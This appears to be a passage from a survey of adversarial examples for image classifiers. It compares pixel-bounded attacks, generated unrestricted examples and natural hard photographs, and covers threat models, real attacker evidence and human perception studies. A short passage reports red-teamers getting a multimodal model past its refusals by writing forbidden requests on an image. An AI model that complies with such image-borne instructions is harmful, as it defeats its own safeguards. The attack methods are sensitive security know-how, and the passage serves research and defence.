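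The proposal lists guess-and-check, which means trying inputs that seem likely to fail, as an attack method alongside pixel optimisation and rotation, so an ImageNet-A-style photograph would have been allowed. Without a starting image, the organisers could not assume the correct label, so at least three people had to look at every picture and agree. The object had to fill half the image, with no part hidden or cut off, and toys and drawings did not count. Because people had to check the pictures, the organisers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day.

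Brown and colleagues also estimated the share of all possible images that a pixel attack can reach. They put the share within 16/255 of any ImageNet test image at one in 10^4494, but their formula gives about one in 10^47354. Neither number is a strong argument for unrestricted attacks, because almost all the remaining images are meaningless static.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, made new images with a generative adversarial network instead of searching for existing ones. The network learns to turn a list of random numbers z and a class y into a picture. The attack adjusts z until the target classifier gives the picture a wrong label. Two other loss terms keep z near a random starting point, so that the images vary, and favor pictures that a separate classifier still assigns to class y. Five crowd workers then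 label each picture, and the majority vote determines its true label.

The paper explains the attack by applying the same argument about linear scores to the entries of z instead of pixel values.

Song and colleagues used generated digits to attack two classifiers of handwritten digits that came with certificates. The certificates guaranteed that perturbations of up to 0.1 could fool one classifier on at most 35.0% of images and the other on at most 5.8%. All the generated digits fooled their target, and people recognised the intended digit in 86.6% of those made for the first classifier and 88.8% of those made for the second. The researchers point out that the certificates remained valid because the attack belongs to a different threat model.

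The digits that Song and colleagues made against an adversarially trained network transferred only moderately to five other classifiers, which misclassified between 4.9% and 22.9% of them. Adding optimised pixel noise of up to 0.3 raised these rates to between 15.1% and 37.0%.

### Images from diffusion models

Most recent work uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture appears. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, add a push from the target classifier to each step. To make a burger that the classifier calls a banana, the attack combines two directions:

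direction = (remove noise, towards "burger") + s · ∇_x log p("banana" | x)

The number s sets the strength of the push. Collins and colleagues found a weakness in this method. The pictures with and without the push were almost identical, so the attack in effect added a small perturbation to an image the generator would have made anyway.

NatADiff, the method Collins and colleagues propose, makes two changes. It averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture, which cancels much of the fine pixel pattern. It also steers the generator partly towards the prompt "banana and burger", because they think natural errors often arise when a picture contains features of the wrong class.

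They compared it with other attacks by generating adversarial images against ResNet-50 and testing them on eight other networks. Besides PGD and AutoAttack, the comparison includes three attacks that edit a photograph without a limit on pixel changes: NCF changes its colours, DiffAttack perturbs a diffusion model's internal representation of it, and ACA alters its content. The last column below shows the average error rate on the eight other networks.

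| Attack | Starts from a photograph | Error of ResNet-50 | Mean error of other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| PGD | Yes | 99.4% | 7.3% |
| AutoAttack | Yes | 100% | 8.2% |
| NCF | Yes | 74.8% | 30.0% |
| DiffAttack | Yes | 92.5% | 41.6% |
| ACA | Yes | 78.8% | 49.6% |
| AdvDiff method | No | 99.9% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff | No | 99.3% | 64.3% |

The figures for AdvDiff and NatADiff come from attacks targeting the wrong class most similar in meaning to the right one. With a random wrong class as the target, the means drop to 31.4% for AdvDiff and 51.8% for NatADiff.

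NatADiff's 64.3% success rate should be interpreted with caution because the prompt asks for both classes, but only one counts as correct. If a picture really shows a burger and a banana, a network that answers "banana" has not clearly made a mistake. Collins and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in another experiment, where visible distortions inflated the success rate.

The images also resemble real failures less than the name suggests. The version in the table has an FID to ImageNet-A of 95.9, slightly worse than the 94.7 for the ordinary photographs that the other attacks started from. The version with random targets is closer, at 77.3, but its images transfer less well and are of lower quality.

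Results for one method can differ greatly between papers. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2025) also made images against ResNet-50 and tested them on three other ImageNet networks. AdvDiff caused errors on only 6.1% to 8.1% of its images, far less than the 38.9% reported above. Another method, AdvDiffuser, reached 29.7% to 32.9%, and the paper's own method, RiskyDiff, reached 39.0% to 42.6%. On a different dataset, NICO++, RiskyDiff reached only 6.4% to 12.7%. The two papers used different target networks, and Collins and colleagues rebuilt AdvDiff's method on a different diffusion model, so a transfer rate depends on the whole experimental set-up as well as the attack.

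Generation is much faster than review by hand. NatADiff takes about 103 seconds per image on one graphics card, so a set as large as ImageNet-A would take about nine days, not counting the time to check whether people agree with the labels.

Many of these papers call their output "natural adversarial examples", as *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* did in 2017. Huang and Tang (2025) write in *ScoreAdv* that their diffusion method can produce an unlimited number of them. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) cites the ImageNet-A paper alongside AdvDiffuser, whose title includes the phrase "natural adversarial example synthesis". A generated image does not show that a camera will ever record anything like it, so it is better to call it a generated unrestricted adversarial example and keep "natural" for photographs.

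### Selected or computed, tied or free

ImageNet-A and PGD differ in two separate ways that are usually treated as one. The first is whether inputs are selected or computed. An input is selected if it exists independently of the model and the model's outputs only determine whether it is kept. It is computed if the model's outputs or gradients are used to construct it. Square Attack's inputs are computed, even though it uses no gradients, because each change depends on the model's outputs for earlier ones. The second difference is whether the input has to stay close to a starting image.

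| | Tied to a starting image | Free of one |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | Rotations of one photograph, tried until one fails | ImageNet-A |
| Computed | PGD, DiffAttack, ACA | Song and colleagues' digits, AdvDiff, NatADiff |

Natural adversarial examples can also be selected from the frames of a single video of one scene. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a video of a swimming alligator in which classifiers' answers changed erratically from frame to frame and included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

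An attack labeled "unrestricted" can still limit the size of its perturbation, so the label alone doesn't determine which cell the attack belongs in. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating unrestricted attacks with human participants, includes a variant of the method that won a 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet. That method starts from an existing image and searches for the smallest perturbation budget that works on a group of networks.

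Researchers also disagree about whether an unedited photograph counts as a special case of a norm-bounded attack. Collins and colleagues allow a perturbation of zero, so every misclassified photograph is a "constrained" example. Song and colleagues require the network to classify the starting image correctly, which excludes such photographs. Robust accuracy matches the first convention, since it counts an image that the network misclassifies unchanged as a failure.

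AdvDiff, which needs no starting image, has lower transfer rates than ACA and DiffAttack, which both edit photographs. Freedom from a starting image therefore does not explain why failures carry over to other networks. ACA and DiffAttack can both change a photograph by far more than a pixel budget allows, which may explain their higher rates. DiffAttack is still designed to keep its changes hard to see, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) finds that this lowers its success on other networks, especially convolutional ones.

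## Who can produce each kind of failure

Hendrycks and colleagues spent months on ImageNet-A because they wanted 7,500 clear photographs, but an attacker may need only one that a classifier mislabels. Producing a norm-bounded perturbation usually takes more access and preparation than finding such a photograph.

| | Norm-bounded perturbation | Natural adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Its weights, a similar model to attack instead, or many queries | Its answers, or knowledge of its past errors |
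| Skill | Running attack code, and adapting it if the defence hides gradients | Recognising a wrong answer |
| Main cost | Computation for each image, and engineering | Finding pictures and trying them |
| Control over the input | Nearly exact control of every pixel | Choice of which photograph to send |

### Five sets of allowed actions

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may do to the input. They define five sets of allowed actions and look for a plausible scenario for each:

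- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers face this restriction and found no convincing case.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to show that match, but viewers will put up with cropping or with footage filmed off a television screen.
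- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may supply anything that looks real to a person. Suppose a group of people banned from a building want to get any one of their number past its face recognition cameras while guards watch the entrance. They can use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may supply anything that carries the required content. A spammer can design an image from scratch, provided that it delivers the advertisement.
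- Unconstrained input: the attacker may supply anything at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show it whatever works.

The norm-bounded threat model is closest to indistinguishable perturbation, but the two match only loosely. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, yet for most photographs it is a large change in any of the usual norms, so a small norm bound excludes it. Natural adversarial examples are content-constrained inputs, with the added restriction that the attacker may not edit the picture. Most would also pass as non-suspicious because they are real photographs.

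An attacker with more freedom can still use a method designed for one with less. A spammer could run PGD on an existing advertisement but could just as well redraw it, so a defence against PGD blocks only one of the spammer's options. Gilmer and colleagues also use this relationship to detect faulty evaluations. If a defence seems to do better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one, the test was probably incomplete.

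### Why a defence against small changes may secure little

Gilmer and colleagues' case against these defences rests on three premises, the last of them mostly implicit:

1. Attackers can usually choose or make the input they send.
2. Finding an input that fails is usually cheaper than computing a small perturbation.
3. Attackers use the cheapest method that works.

It follows that a defence covering only small changes to a given image leaves attackers' preferred methods untouched.

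The paper argues that attackers can choose the input, using scenarios that other researchers had cited to justify such defences. Malware authors write the whole program, so they have no reason to start from a randomly drawn sample and alter it slightly. Drivers who want to avoid traffic camera fines can coat their number plates with a spray meant to overexpose the plates in photographs, which would work even if people rather than software read the photographs. Attackers have less choice when the content matters. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a particular person needs pictures of that person, but can still alter them visibly.

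The main example of an easier method is knocking over a stop sign. Researchers have fooled sign classifiers with printed patterns, and papers on defences often cite this as a danger to self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down and some junctions never had the sign they needed.

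The example is better evidence of how much effort an attack takes than of how classifiers fail. If the stop sign is no longer standing, a car that reports no sign has made no labelling error, and human drivers will not see a sign either. An attacker who wanted only self-driving cars to run the junction would still have a reason to use a printed pattern, although whether attackers need such concealment is a separate question.

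The Not Hotdog phone app, which detects whether a picture contains a hot dog, gives better evidence about classifiers. It is reasonably accurate on ordinary photographs. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for the app's hashtag and found many users who had fooled it, apparently without expertise in machine learning or knowledge of how the app worked. Some had staged a scene, but others had just photographed a granola bar or a traffic cone. People tend to post their successes, so we can't tell from the tweets how many attempts each success took.

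In an experiment on handwritten digits, the paper counts the queries needed to find an error. It uses the network by Madry and colleagues, which was then the best defence against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 and which nobody had broken within that limit. The attack drew randomly placed straight lines across a digit, which usually leaves the digit readable. It needed a median of six queries and used no gradients or information about the network's design or training data.

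### The test-set attack

The simplest attack changes nothing. In the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model makes an error. If the model's error rate is r and the images are independent draws from the usual source, the expected number of tries E follows from a short calculation. The attacker always makes one try, and with probability 1 − r it fails and the search starts again:

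E = 1 + (1 − r)E, so E = 1/r

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. If it lowers a network's accuracy from 89.22% to 81.88%, for example, the expected number of tries needed to find an error falls from about 9.3 to 5.5, and the chance of finding one within ten tries rises from 68% to 86%.

The same formula shows how much an attacker gains from gradients. An ordinary network misclassifies almost every image after a white-box attack, so one try is usually enough, and computing a perturbation takes fewer tries than searching for an unmodified image that fools the network. The gap is much smaller for a well-defended network. Against AdvXL's largest network, an attacker who draws ImageNet images at random needs about 6.2 tries without changing them (at 83.9% accuracy) and 3.4 with a white-box attack (at 71.0%). Both figures are somewhat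 too low because some ImageNet labels are wrong.

A targeted attack is much harder this way. If a classifier with 200 classes spread its 10.78% of errors evenly over the 199 wrong labels, an attacker who needed one particular label would need 1,846 tries on average. Real errors are less evenly spread, so some wrong labels would be much easier to get than others.

### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 paper but disagreed with its treatment of errors, and a separate subsection gives his view. His co-authors hold that a classifier should be easier to attack if it errs on a larger share of possible inputs. Goodfellow replies that the size of this share is mostly irrelevant, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared by different models.

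FGSM produces exactly one altered picture for each starting image, so its outputs together take up zero volume in the space of images. Yet most undefended networks misclassify nearly all of them, and anyone with the gradient can compute them.

Goodfellow also proposes choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a share p of the images comes from pixel attackers. A defence pays off when its gain on those images outweighs its loss on the rest. Compared with CLIP, the adversarially trained ΔCLIP gains 60.0 points on attacked ImageNet images and loses 1.8 on ordinary ones. The two are equally accurate overall when

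(1 − p) × 1.8 = p × 60.0

which gives p ≈ 2.9%. An example in the 2018 paper, with a different defence, puts the threshold at 7.1%. The calculation only counts attackers who stay within the pixel budget. If the same people send unmodified photographs instead, ΔCLIP's gain is irrelevant.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculated how much an attacker can raise a classifier's error rate by repeating a single mistake. An attacker needs 50 tries on average to find an image that a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate gets wrong. If the attacker can submit 10,000 images and uses that image for all the remaining tries, the classifier gets 99.51% of them wrong.

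On this view, it matters little whether the attacker needs 9.3 tries or 5.5. Better ordinary accuracy would not solve the problem, because keeping total errors below 5% in the CIFAR-10 example would require an ordinary error rate of about 0.01%. Adding a fixed amount of randomness to the answers is not enough either, since the attacker can look for an image that the model usually gets wrong. Goodfellow suggests models that keep changing after deployment as a direction for research, and gives only a simple demonstration.

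How much a low error rate helps depends on what happens to an attacker after a failed try. In one of Goodfellow's examples, people try to enter a secure building wearing glasses printed with a computed pattern. If they have to test the glasses at the door, a guard may arrest them after the first failure, so a low error rate deters them. If they can buy the same face recognition system and test it at home, they can arrive with a pair that works. Someone uploading fake images to a site that screens for them can try many candidates from anonymous accounts and then spread the one that gets through. The difference between 9.3 and 5.5 tries therefore hardly matters on the upload site, though it is important at the guarded door.

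### What attackers have done so far

Criminals attack image classifiers, and the recorded methods are mostly crude. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million pictures from two Chinese social platforms and found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements altered to get past automatic filters. The advertisers had added visible noise or texture, blurred the picture, or converted it to grayscale to defeat filters that look for skin colour. Of these images, 35.6% got past all four detectors tested, including Google's and Baidu's. This is not attackers' overall success rate, because the study counted only images that evaded at least one detector.

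In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for attackers who use gradients, after a seminar where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". They found no incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that stemmed from computed adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector screens web pages for phishing. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, the great majority of which looked unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller group that they examined closely, the researchers found the cropping, masking and blurring that the NIST taxonomy also cites.

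Apruzzese and colleagues add that developers could not have predicted most of the changes behind the detector's failures. That fits the test-set attack, in which phishers send whatever they have and some of it gets through, better than it fits PGD. But the sample consists of pages on which the detector was unsure, and a successful gradient attack can make a detector confidently wrong. The reviewers may therefore never have seen the best computed attacks. The researchers concede that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can yet prove whether they do.

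Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, partly fill this gap. They ran detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 of the misses by hand. For the four detectors that compare logos, plainly visible differences accounted for 35.1% to 76.0% of the misses. Phishers had removed logos, recoloured them or added text. Some misses may not have been caused by evasion, since 19.4% of those by one detector, Phishpedia, involved logos that were merely out of date.

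The remaining missed logos looked much like the genuine ones. Ji and colleagues think some may have been deliberately perturbed, since many scored just below the detector's threshold for recognising the brand, but ordinary variation could also have produced those scores. The researchers had also retrained the detectors, so phishers could not have computed a perturbation against those exact networks, although one computed on another model might have worked on them too.

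Skilled attackers may work without gradients even when they are competing for efficiency. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past detectors whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and that both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team was the last to submit and the third-placed team the first, so the number of queries alone does not reflect how much time people spent.

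Professional testers have had similar experiences with newer systems. Microsoft's team for attacking AI products found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). One model that took both images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when the testers wrote the same sort of instructions on a picture, without trying to hide them.

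Two practical obstacles affect attackers who search for failures as well as those who compute them. Many systems give no clear feedback, so attackers may not know which attempt failed or why. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers of checks. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and only the few remaining events reach the deep-learning model. An attacker who needs nine tries against the model alone may therefore be blocked before completing them.

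Surveys of practitioners provide little evidence of how often attacks happen, but they help explain why so few are on record. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Apruzzese and colleagues report that when practitioners in another survey were asked whether they secured their systems, the reply was "Why do so?" Organisations with that attitude would probably miss a subtle attack. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, also see a mismatch between research and practice, because academics often study a model alone while companies use it as part of a larger system.

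The list of known attacks may also overstate the threat from malicious attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. It repeatedly finds that academics carried out the attack themselves, sometimes on a product in use, with no indication of who would do it maliciously.

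All this supports Gilmer and colleagues' premise that attackers prefer low-effort methods, at least up to 2023, when the phishing data end. Evidence on whether attackers use gradients has hardly grown since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese's earlier work for the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system.

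### Computed patterns on commercial cars

Researchers have tested computed attacks on commercial products most thoroughly with traffic signs. The attacker sticks a printed pattern on a sign, where it is plainly visible and must work from different distances and angles and in different light. The pattern is a content-preserving perturbation that far exceeds the usual pixel budgets, but the attacker still computes it by optimising against a model.

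*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system without access to its internals. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such results hold more widely. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four 2023 and 2024 car models from popular brands. They computed the patterns on two publicly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, using three published attack methods. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so there were five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations of pair, detector and method. They drove past each sign three times.

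| Attack method | Success on other models in its original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two successes both involved the stop sign on the same car, and both worked on every run. FTE had the best previous record and had fooled one commercial car in its own paper, but it failed on all four cars here.

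Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars remember signs. Once such a car has detected a sign, it keeps the result until it has passed the spot, even if the sign has been out of sight for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the pattern works independently at each with 90% probability, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

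0.9^20 ≈ 12%

Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. A pattern with a 5% chance of working at each of 20 moments has a probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of working at least once. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the cars. When they accounted for memory in their calculations for hidden signs, the success rates of some published attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

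Memory cannot account for all the failed attacks, because the one car without it resisted all six patterns, and the car that was fooled by two of them has memory. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public models must also matter.

The low average matters less to Gilmer and colleagues' argument than it seems to. An attacker could borrow or rent cars, as Wang and colleagues did. As with Goodfellow's secure building, anyone who can test patterns in private can discard the 28 combinations that fail and use one of the two that work. The result would threaten only owners of one car model. A bag over the sign would still be cheaper and would hide it from every car, but it would also hide the sign from human drivers.

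### Where attacks have become cheaper

Public models have made access easier to get. The patterns that fooled the car came from detectors that anyone can obtain, and a company that builds its product on an open model such as Llama 3.2 Vision gives attackers much of what they need for a white-box attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most commercial AI systems do not give full access to the model, so gradient attacks on those systems still depend on a similar model or on queries.

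Public tools have lowered the skill required. AutoAttack needs no tuning, and *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that compares gradient attacks under the same conditions, which makes it easier to pick an effective one. Public tools for physical attacks have lagged behind. None of the three traffic-sign methods came with public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them from the papers and consulted their authors.

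Attackers can also work without the gradient, as in Square Attack on images. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a similar random search on files, which needs more guesses than a gradient-based attack but no knowledge of the model's internals.

Searching has also become easier, because ImageNet-A is a free collection of photographs that fool classifiers. OpenCLIP classifies 63.8% of them correctly, so an attacker who submitted them in random order would need about 2.8 tries on average to get an error.

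Cheaper computation may change attackers' behaviour less than it seems. In a tweet that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark for defenders to recognise, rather than the optimisation.

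## What a human observer can notice

Researchers often call adversarial images "imperceptible", but the word can stand for any of three properties:

- Invisible change: a person who sees the altered image beside the original cannot tell them apart.
- Unsuspicious image: a person who sees the image on its own takes it for an ordinary picture.
- Plain label: a person can readily say what the picture shows.

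A stop sign with a printed pattern stuck to it is still plainly a stop sign, but the pattern is visible, so the sign looks unsuspicious only if passers-by take the pattern for graffiti. A norm-bounded attack is meant to change an image invisibly. If it succeeds and the original was a clear, ordinary photograph, the altered copy also looks unsuspicious and its correct label is plain. A natural adversarial example has no original to compare it with, so an observer can judge only whether its label is plain and whether it looks suspicious. The candle photograph has to plainly show a candle and look like a normal photograph.

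### How closely a norm follows vision

Gilmer and colleagues agree that a small enough perturbation is invisible, but they say the usual norms are a poor approximation of what people see. They reprint a figure by Wang and Bovik in which images at the same L2 distance from an original look very different from one another.

A calculation shows how this can happen. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of

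√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2

Raising all the values makes the picture slightly brighter, while raising a random half and lowering the rest makes it grainy. Turning a black square of 7 × 7 pixels white gives almost the same L2 norm, √(7 × 7 × 3) ≈ 12.1, and a viewer would probably spot the square at once on a dark background. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 excludes the square but does not distinguish the brightening from the grain.

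Norm bounds also exclude changes that people can hardly see, such as a shift of one pixel. If the left half of an image is black and the right half white, moving the picture one pixel to the right turns one column of 224 pixels from white to black. The L-infinity norm of that change is 1, about 32 times a budget of 8/255. Its L2 norm is √(224 × 3) ≈ 25.9, more than twice the largest L2 norm possible within that budget.

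Raising the perturbation budget to allow more subtle changes also allows visible ones. Gilmer and colleagues write that visibility also depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

### Budgets at which people notice

Few studies show people the original image next to the altered copy. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people rated 31 such pairs as 1 (the images looked alike), 2 (they differed, but not annoyingly) or 3 (the difference was annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255.

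In other studies, participants see one image at a time and judge whether it has been altered, which tests whether it looks suspicious. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people using photographs of birds. After seeing examples of altered and unaltered pictures, participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but identified most of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255.

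*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower rates for an attack called M-Attack-V2. Participants flagged 27.4% of the perturbed images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255, although they knew to look for perturbations. The two surveys used different pictures and attacks. Half of the images were altered in the 2026 study, compared with four-fifths in the bird survey, where each photograph appeared in five versions that people could compare from memory.

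Perturbations with the same budget can differ greatly in how noticeable they are, depending on the attack method. In a second test in the 2026 paper, ten people looked at 40 images that four methods had perturbed with a budget of 16/255, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They chose 84% of the images from AnyAttack but about 30% of those from M-Attack-V2. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 seems to be near the limit of what prepared viewers can see, and 8/255 is visible in at least some pictures.

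Perceptual distance measures try to follow vision more closely. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical. A slight overall brightening barely lowers it, because the local pattern survives, while grain with the same norm lowers it more. LPIPS compares the features that a trained network extracts from each image, and equals 0 when they are identical. *RAID* (2025), a set of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, lists both measures for three budgets:

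| Budget | LPIPS (mean ± standard deviation) | SSIM (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS is almost as large as its mean, so images with the same perturbation budget vary widely in measured distortion. Neither measure shows when people begin to see a difference, so RAID does not call even the 8/255 images imperceptible.

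### Small changes that sway people

If adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, none could fool a person, because an image that changes someone's answer has changed what they perceive. Elsayed and colleagues make this point in their 2018 paper, in which they tried to fool people with perturbations computed on neural networks.

"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" describes an attack on ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the image away from its centre, as the eye does. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 32/255, which people could notice but which did not change the class for anyone with time to look. The control images used the same perturbation flipped upside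 down, so that it no longer lined up with the picture.

Most participants did worse with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that the aligned perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), or 0.66 standard deviations.

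A perturbation this large might cause errors by covering part of the object. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed people pictures that fit neither answer, such as an airplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. People chose the targeted class more than half the time. But when Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the cat and dog test, people still misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accept that covered detail may explain part of the original effect.

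Their later experiments used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. Each experiment had nearly 400 participants:

| Photograph | The two versions | Choices in the predicted direction, above the 50% expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a cat | Altered towards "cat"; altered away from it | 3 to 5 points |
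| Shows something else | Altered towards "cat"; same perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Shows something else | Altered towards two different wrong classes | 5 to 7 points |

In the last experiment, people gave different answers about the same pair of pictures when the question changed, so they were not just choosing the more distorted one. People also preferred perturbations computed on a transformer to those computed on a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations tended to follow edges in the photograph.

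Perturbations affect people far less than they affect networks. At a perturbation size of 2/255, people chose the answer the perturbation favored in 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to create the perturbations. People made relatively few errors when classifying a single perturbed image, even at 16/255. This supports the usual assumption that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, even though people pick up some of the patterns that mislead networks.

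Psychologists have also asked whether people can guess a machine's wrong answers. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they can, for images ranging from television static to handwritten digits and 3D objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and machines, which fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled which images and answers they offered. Most of this dispute concerns conspicuous images, so it does not overturn the 2023 results for small perturbations. However, participants in the 2023 experiments had to choose between two options, and limited answer choices are one of the features in dispute.

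### Human accuracy and wrong labels on ImageNet-A

A hard photograph is a natural adversarial example only if people label it correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues used human reviewers to ensure this for ImageNet-A.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* tested people on a related set, ImageNet-A-Plus. Its builders cropped the photographs to remove background, dropped those with very small objects, and kept 3,286 that ResNet-50 still misclassified. Four people studied three training images of each class. Two scored below 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and left the experiment. The other two labelled 600 images from the new set and scored 79.5% and 76.7%. At least one of them was right on 553 images, or 92%. The best network in the comparison, from 2020, scored 49.6% on the full set.

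These scores do not carry over directly to ImageNet-A. Cropping makes the object easier to see, but the second round of filtering removed the photographs that became easy for the network. Some of the human errors may also be correct answers to wrongly labelled pictures. While cropping, volunteers discarded 127 ImageNet-A photographs because they showed several of the listed classes or because nobody could recognise the object even when they knew the label. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contains no ambulance.

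*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how much this kind of filter raises the share of wrong labels. Guo ran a version of the ImageNet-A filter on 10,000 ImageNet validation images from the same 200 classes, whose labels people had since rechecked. The original labels were wrong for 6.5% of all the images and for 24.1% of those that passed the filter.

The published ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks and colleagues reviewed by hand, appears to have far fewer wrong labels. One annotator checked 200 of its photographs for Guo without seeing any model's answers, and reached a decision on 140. The annotator judged 10% of those 140 labels wrong (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). The annotator had missed 29% of the wrong labels in a control set, and correcting for that raises the estimate to 14%. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed that the label was wrong for only 4.0% of a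 larger sample, but they caught just one of the errors that the annotator found, so their figure is probably too low.

If about 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that always names the right object would score only about 90%, and small differences between models near that level mean little. The 60 photographs that the annotator could not decide are a bigger problem for the definition, because a photograph that leaves a careful person unsure does not have a plain label, whatever its listed class. Counting all 60 labels as right puts the share of wrong labels at 7%, and counting them all as wrong puts it at 37%. However, there was only one annotator, and the graduate students who built the set had memorised the classes.

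### Neighbouring video frames

Two neighbouring frames of an unedited video can look nearly identical. If a model misclassifies only one of them, an observer can compare this natural failure with the other frame, as they would compare a perturbed image with its original. But even a camera movement that shifts the image by one pixel can change pixel values by more than the usual norm bounds allow.

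Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, built two test sets from nearby video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. They picked a random frame from each video as the anchor and took up to ten frames before it and ten after it, about 0.3 seconds on either side. Four experts compared every frame with its anchor, because fast movement can change a scene considerably in that time.

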